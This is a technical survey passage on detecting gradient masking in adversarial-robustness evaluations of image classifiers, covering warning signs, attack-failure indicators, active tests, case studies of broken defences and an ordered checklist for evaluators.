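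| Saturated softmax | No help | No help | Helps if it uses the logits directly |
| Random choices in the model | Little help | Helps | Helps only if the old loss was also unsuitable |
| Very long computation | Little help | Little help | Little help |
| Sharp curvature near the image | Often helps | Often helps | Sometimes helps |

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A new starting point has the same problem, and the average of many zeros is still zero. The average loss over noisy copies does change as the pixel moves, because more of the copies round up, but the gradients at the individual copies don't contain this information. (The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients only if the loss has no jumps.)

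An attacker can estimate the slope from differences between average losses, or use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA keeps the rounding when it computes the model's output, but treats the rounding as having a slope of 1 when it computes the gradient. For a pixel at 0.53 that rounds to 0.5, it uses the classifier's gradient at 0.5. These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

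When the softmax is saturated, the choice of loss matters most. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked 100 images on a network trained with defensive distillation, which saturates the softmax. The network's accuracy was 99% under APGD with cross-entropy loss and 0% with DLR loss.

For random models, the usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). Restarts may add errors, but some of these will be due to chance.

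In very long computations, signed steps solve the problem of a small gradient, but they don't help when the computer has rounded the gradient to zero or when its direction is mostly numerical error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* avoids differentiating through a defence's optimisation loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

Sharp curvature is where noise helps most. A random first step beat a gradient step on one of the networks in the R+FGSM tests. A more extreme example is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The loss jumps whenever a small change to the image alters which activations are largest. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that 400 steps of PGD seemed to hit adversarial examples only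 by chance. They then used 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps, or two million copies per image. This reduced accuracy to 0.16% on an adversarially trained version with a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%. (Their text proposes estimating slopes from differences in the output, while their formula averages gradients, so it isn't clear which they used.)

These causes can occur together, and masking can be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree and proposes several metrics for it, since most existing tests give only a yes-or-no answer.

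### Five warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest gradient masking. Each should be impossible, or nearly so, if the gradient-based attack is working well.

If a single-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack has probably become stuck, because with enough steps it can reach any point that a single step reaches. Its steps may also have been too small or too few. Ten steps of ε/20 cover only half the budget, while FGSM uses all of it.

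**A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker has all of a black-box attacker's information and more, so its attack should be at least as strong. But black-box attacks sometimes get more computation, and a small gap can mean that the white-box attack used a poor loss. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack was two points stronger than APGD with cross-entropy loss, although *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* concludes that their training method doesn't obfuscate gradients.

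The gap also doesn't measure how far an evaluation has overestimated robustness. On FeaScatter, accuracy under Square Attack was 5 points lower than under APGD on cross-entropy, but accuracy under targeted APGD was 22 points lower still. Transferred examples are an even weaker check. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

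**Random sampling can find adversarial examples that gradients miss.** The suggested test draws 100,000 or more random points from the box. Random noise barely changes most models' outputs, so a gradient-based attack should easily find any error that noise can find. If it doesn't, the gradients may be masked, unless the model itself is random. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a generative classifier for MNIST to below 50% with a few thousand random perturbations. They then discovered that the perturbations had little to do with it, because the classifier misclassified even unchanged images 5–10% of the time.

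**A success rate that doesn't increase with the budget ε can be a sign of gradient masking.** A larger box contains the smaller one and every adversarial example in it. However, if the evaluator increases ε without increasing the step size or the number of steps, the attack may not be able to reach the new part of the box. Carrying successes over from smaller budgets is also a mistake, because the success rate then can't fall, even if the attack gets worse.

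**An unlimited budget doesn't give a 100% success rate.** With ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other image. Even with ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same plain grey. A model without randomness gives all these grey images the same label, so its true robust accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes is at most 10%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, an iterative attack with momentum left 16% accuracy on one ballot-reading network at ε = 255/255. On another network, FGSM reduced accuracy to 0% at this budget while the iterative attacks did not, so two of the warning signs appeared together.

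This last sign, the failure of an unlimited attack, can also be a false alarm. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on six published robust models, using ten images for each. The attacks failed on at least two images for every model, and the researchers called all six evaluations unreliable. On one of the models, Carmon and colleagues' network, the attacks failed for three or four images. But on nine ordinary models of a broadly similar kind, Xie and colleagues' 17 attacks later found hardly anything that AutoAttack had missed. An unlimited attack passes through images very unlike the training data, and it can get stuck there even if the gradients near the original image are sound.

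Conversely, a model's gradients can be useful over long distances but useless within 8/255 of the image, so a successful unlimited attack doesn't rule out masking. Most of these signs depend on comparing two attacks, and the comparison reveals nothing if both miss the same adversarial examples.

### Why stable restarts prove little

Robust accuracy that stays the same over many restarts doesn't rule out gradient masking, because the attack may fail in the same way from every start. Developers often report this result and conclude that their model doesn't mask its gradients.

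In the earlier three-class example, the left half of the image affects only class A's logit, and the right half affects only the logit of class B, the only wrong class the attack can reach. Suppose the image has 3,072 pixel values and all the values within each half have equal effects. Uniform noise then typically changes the gap between A's and B's logits by about 0.06. The gap is 1, about 16 times as large, so almost no random start raises B's logit above A's.

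Every run on the margin loss therefore targets A and stops with the correct class ahead by 0.5. The final losses are identical, but the end points are far apart because the pixels in the right half keep their random starting values. This closely resembles Mądry and colleagues' finding of many distant maxima with nearly equal losses, yet the model has an adversarial example that a different loss would find at once.

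Restarts measure how much the result depends on the starting point. If accuracy falls as restarts increase, as it did for logit pairing, a single run was not enough. If it doesn't, the attack may be close to the best possible or may be failing in the same way from every start. Even with 100 restarts, the attack badly overestimated the robustness of the defences with imbalanced gradients.

A smooth, repeatable attack is not evidence that a model is robust. In Durgule's experiments, the loss curves and the alignment of successive gradients looked similar on adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

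### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues developed six automatic checks that look for specific faults in an attack.

| Indicator | Triggered when | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Average over noise |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different point | Return the best point found |
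| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a substitute model but not the target | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Another loss |

For example, if the loss at an image is 0.50 and the losses at 100 points very close to it differ from this by 0.08 on average, the relative change is 16% and the second indicator triggers. If an attack improves its best loss by 1.5 over the run and by 0.02 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 1.3% of the improvement and the fourth indicator triggers.

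In 2021, the PGD implementations in four popular Python libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) had a fault called silent success. They returned the last point of the run even if an earlier point had fooled the model.

Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to repair attacks on seven defences whose original evaluations were faulty. For k-Winners-Take-All, the repairs included averaging over 2,000 noisy points, returning the best point and running more steps. Together they reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still triggered, so the attack probably had room to improve. Another defence had 48% accuracy after ten PGD steps and 0% after 100.

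The same experiments show that relying on one loss is risky. DLR was the better choice on the distilled network, but on two defences that reject suspicious images it left 68% and 20% accuracy, while cross-entropy left 3% and 2%. On the second defence, the class scores tended to be nearly equal far from the training data, which made DLR's denominator extremely small.

Pintor and colleagues included an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one as examples of sound evaluations, and none of the indicators triggered on either. However, they warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator triggers. The three-class example would trigger none of the six, because its gradient exists and is stable, the attack converges, and an unlimited budget would let A overtake the correct class.

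### Active tests

A more direct way to check an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the original attack on it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the box around the image, and others on its edge.
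2. Pass all the points through the defended network, keeping every layer except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Scale the new layer so that its logits have a similar range to those of the original model.
5. Run the attack from the original image and record whether it finds a point in the second class.

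Every edge point from step 1 is a valid adversarial example for the modified model, so the attack should succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of at least 95%. They also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries, because a test that random guessing can pass doesn't measure the attack's strength.

The test's difficulty needs tuning. Adding inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the edge points makes it harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if it then does much better than random guessing.

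The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences. In one case, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, in training mode, so the model behaved differently during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, which raised the attack's success rate on the test to 100%. The same attack reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

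Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move inputs away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because its modified models always classify the original image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test hard enough for that defence.

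Replacing the last layer also limits what the test covers. The modified model has only two classes, so an attack can't fail by targeting the wrong competing class, and the DLR loss is undefined because it needs three logits. Passing the test is good evidence that the attack can optimise through the defence's earlier layers, but it doesn't show that the loss works on the original classes.

### A loss that matched the defence

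The Odds are Odd, one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020, shows how an attack can fail even when the gradients are sound. It tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input, on the assumption that noise will change the logits of an adversarial example more than those of an ordinary image.

Let y be the predicted class, i any other class, and η the noise. The defence computes

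E[zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] + [z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)],

where the average is over η, and rejects the input if the sum is above a threshold for any i. The first term is the other class's lead under noise, which is normally negative. The second is the predicted class's lead without noise. The sum is near zero if noise makes little difference.

The following invented figures, with a threshold of 2, show how different attacks fare.

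| Input | Other class's lead under noise | Predicted class's lead without noise | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | −5.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | Accepted |
| PGD | −9.0 | 18.0 | 9.0 | Rejected |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | Rejected |
| PGD with EOT | −14.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | Rejected |
| Logit matching | −5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | Accepted |

PGD keeps increasing its loss after the label has changed, so the model ends up unusually confident in the wrong class. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops near the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. Adding EOT to PGD makes the wrong answer more resistant to noise, but the model's confidence remains abnormal. The defence's developers tried all three attacks without much success.

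A successful adversarial example needs ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an unmodified image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

so that the attacked image x′ would have the same logits as x_t. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the defence had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. Logit matching fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected only 17% of the attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged the matching loss over noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the defence rejected ordinary images.

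EOT helped little with PGD's standard loss, but with the right loss it removed the last detections. More steps, restarts or noise samples couldn't have made the standard loss work, because even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would have produced overconfident images that the defence could detect. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the original evaluation, partly because it reported so few results.

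Logit matching is difficult on adversarially trained networks, so it is not a general solution. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether the defence would work better with such a network. No single strategy they used would have broken all 13 defences. Almost all the papers that proposed those defences had already included attacks adapted to them.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the defence that Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated in 2024, had appeared to pass one of the five checks. It classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. When its developers ran an unlimited attack from a blank image, the result had recognisable features of the target class, which suggested that the gradients were useful. AutoAttack's results also seemed plausible.

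Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a very spiky surface. Holding the model's random choices fixed made the surface much smoother but left a large local optimum. They traced this remaining masking to CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers' scores. CrossMax subtracts the highest scores across classes and then across layers, and uses only the third-highest remaining score for each class.

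They then strengthened the attack in stages. The table shows mean accuracies over ten runs on 100 images, at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also replacing CrossMax with a simple average during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the model's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also tuning the steps, the averaging and the loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

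On both datasets, replacing CrossMax made more of a difference than adding EOT, though the order of the changes affects how much each one seems to contribute. The attack computed its perturbations on the simplified model and transferred them to the real one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had found that simplifying a defence in this way worked poorly on some models, so evaluators should try both this method and BPDA.

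The last stage included a margin-type loss, but that wasn't essential. A separate APGD-based attack kept cross-entropy and reached 13.8% on CIFAR-10. It averaged 100 gradients per step and started with three times the permitted budget, then gradually reduced it to the permitted level.

Zimmermann and colleagues' active test would have exposed the problem earlier. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the original evaluation code, the code found only 60% of the planted adversarial examples.

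### Checks in two defences from 2026

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose A3, a module that rescales a network's internal activations. They made it differentiable to reduce the risk of gradient masking, but differentiability rules out only one cause of masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports very strong masking in fully differentiable models.

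They also tested the same trained ResNet-18 with the module switched on and off, which allows a better check. On CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy under 100-step PGD by 8.1 points, from 48.87% to 57.01%, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.6 points, from 46.72% to 47.28%. PGD therefore missed many more adversarial examples with the module on, which is strong evidence that the module partly masks the gradients PGD uses. Checking for the first warning sign would not have revealed this, because PGD was still stronger than FGSM.

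*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* plans a wider set of checks for its defence, an image classifier built from simulated oscillators with random initial states. The paper claims 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The planned checks include AutoAttack's version for random models, Square Attack, transferred examples, sweeps of attack strength, and PGD with five restarts and 10 to 100 steps.

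Square Attack is a good test for the black-box warning sign, and the step counts can reveal an attack that stopped too early. The transferred examples come from a ResNet-50, which is so different from the oscillator network that their failure would mean little. The planned accuracy tests with Gaussian noise don't replace a random search, because they measure average error rather than whether any of 100,000 points fools the model. Five restarts are weak evidence, for the reasons given above.

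The paper averages 20 gradients per step in AutoAttack but only five in PGD, and Zhang and colleagues needed many more on their defence. The paper also evaluates versions with fixed initial states, which separates the effect of randomness from other causes. It lists no active test and no attack designed around the oscillators. Both would be worth running, since Zhang and colleagues note that later attacks have broken essentially every earlier empirical defence that didn't use adversarial training.

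### An order for the checks

The checks work best in an order that finds basic faults before spending computation on a larger search:

1. **Test the code.** Save the perturbed images and use a separate script to check their labels and the size of their perturbations, as Zhang and colleagues did after correcting their own bug. Confirm that the model is in evaluation mode, that the attack uses the correct labels, and that it returns the best point it finds.
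2. **Fix the model's random choices.** Check on a few images that the gradient exists and isn't zero. Use BPDA for operations without a useful derivative, and a loss on the logits if the softmax is saturated.
3. **Restore the randomness.** Average over more and more draws until accuracy stops falling. Measure how often the model misclassifies unchanged images, so that chance errors don't count as successful attacks.
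4. **Run PGD until the loss levels off.** Make sure that the steps can cross the whole box, and try several step sizes.
5. **Change the loss.** Compare cross-entropy with a margin-type loss and with targeted attacks. If the defence rejects suspicious inputs, the loss must also reward inputs that it would accept.
6. **Look for the five warning signs.** Run FGSM, a black-box attack and a random search, then increase the budget in stages up to ε = 1. Investigate any sign that appears before treating it as proof of masking.
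7. **Run an active test with the same attack.** If the attack misses planted examples, improve it and return to step 4.
8. **Attack the defence's most important part.** Replace or simplify one component at a time, and test the resulting perturbations on the complete model.
9. **Add restarts and an attack ensemble.** Restarts multiply the computation, so they are most useful once a single run works well. Report the remaining accuracy as an upper bound.
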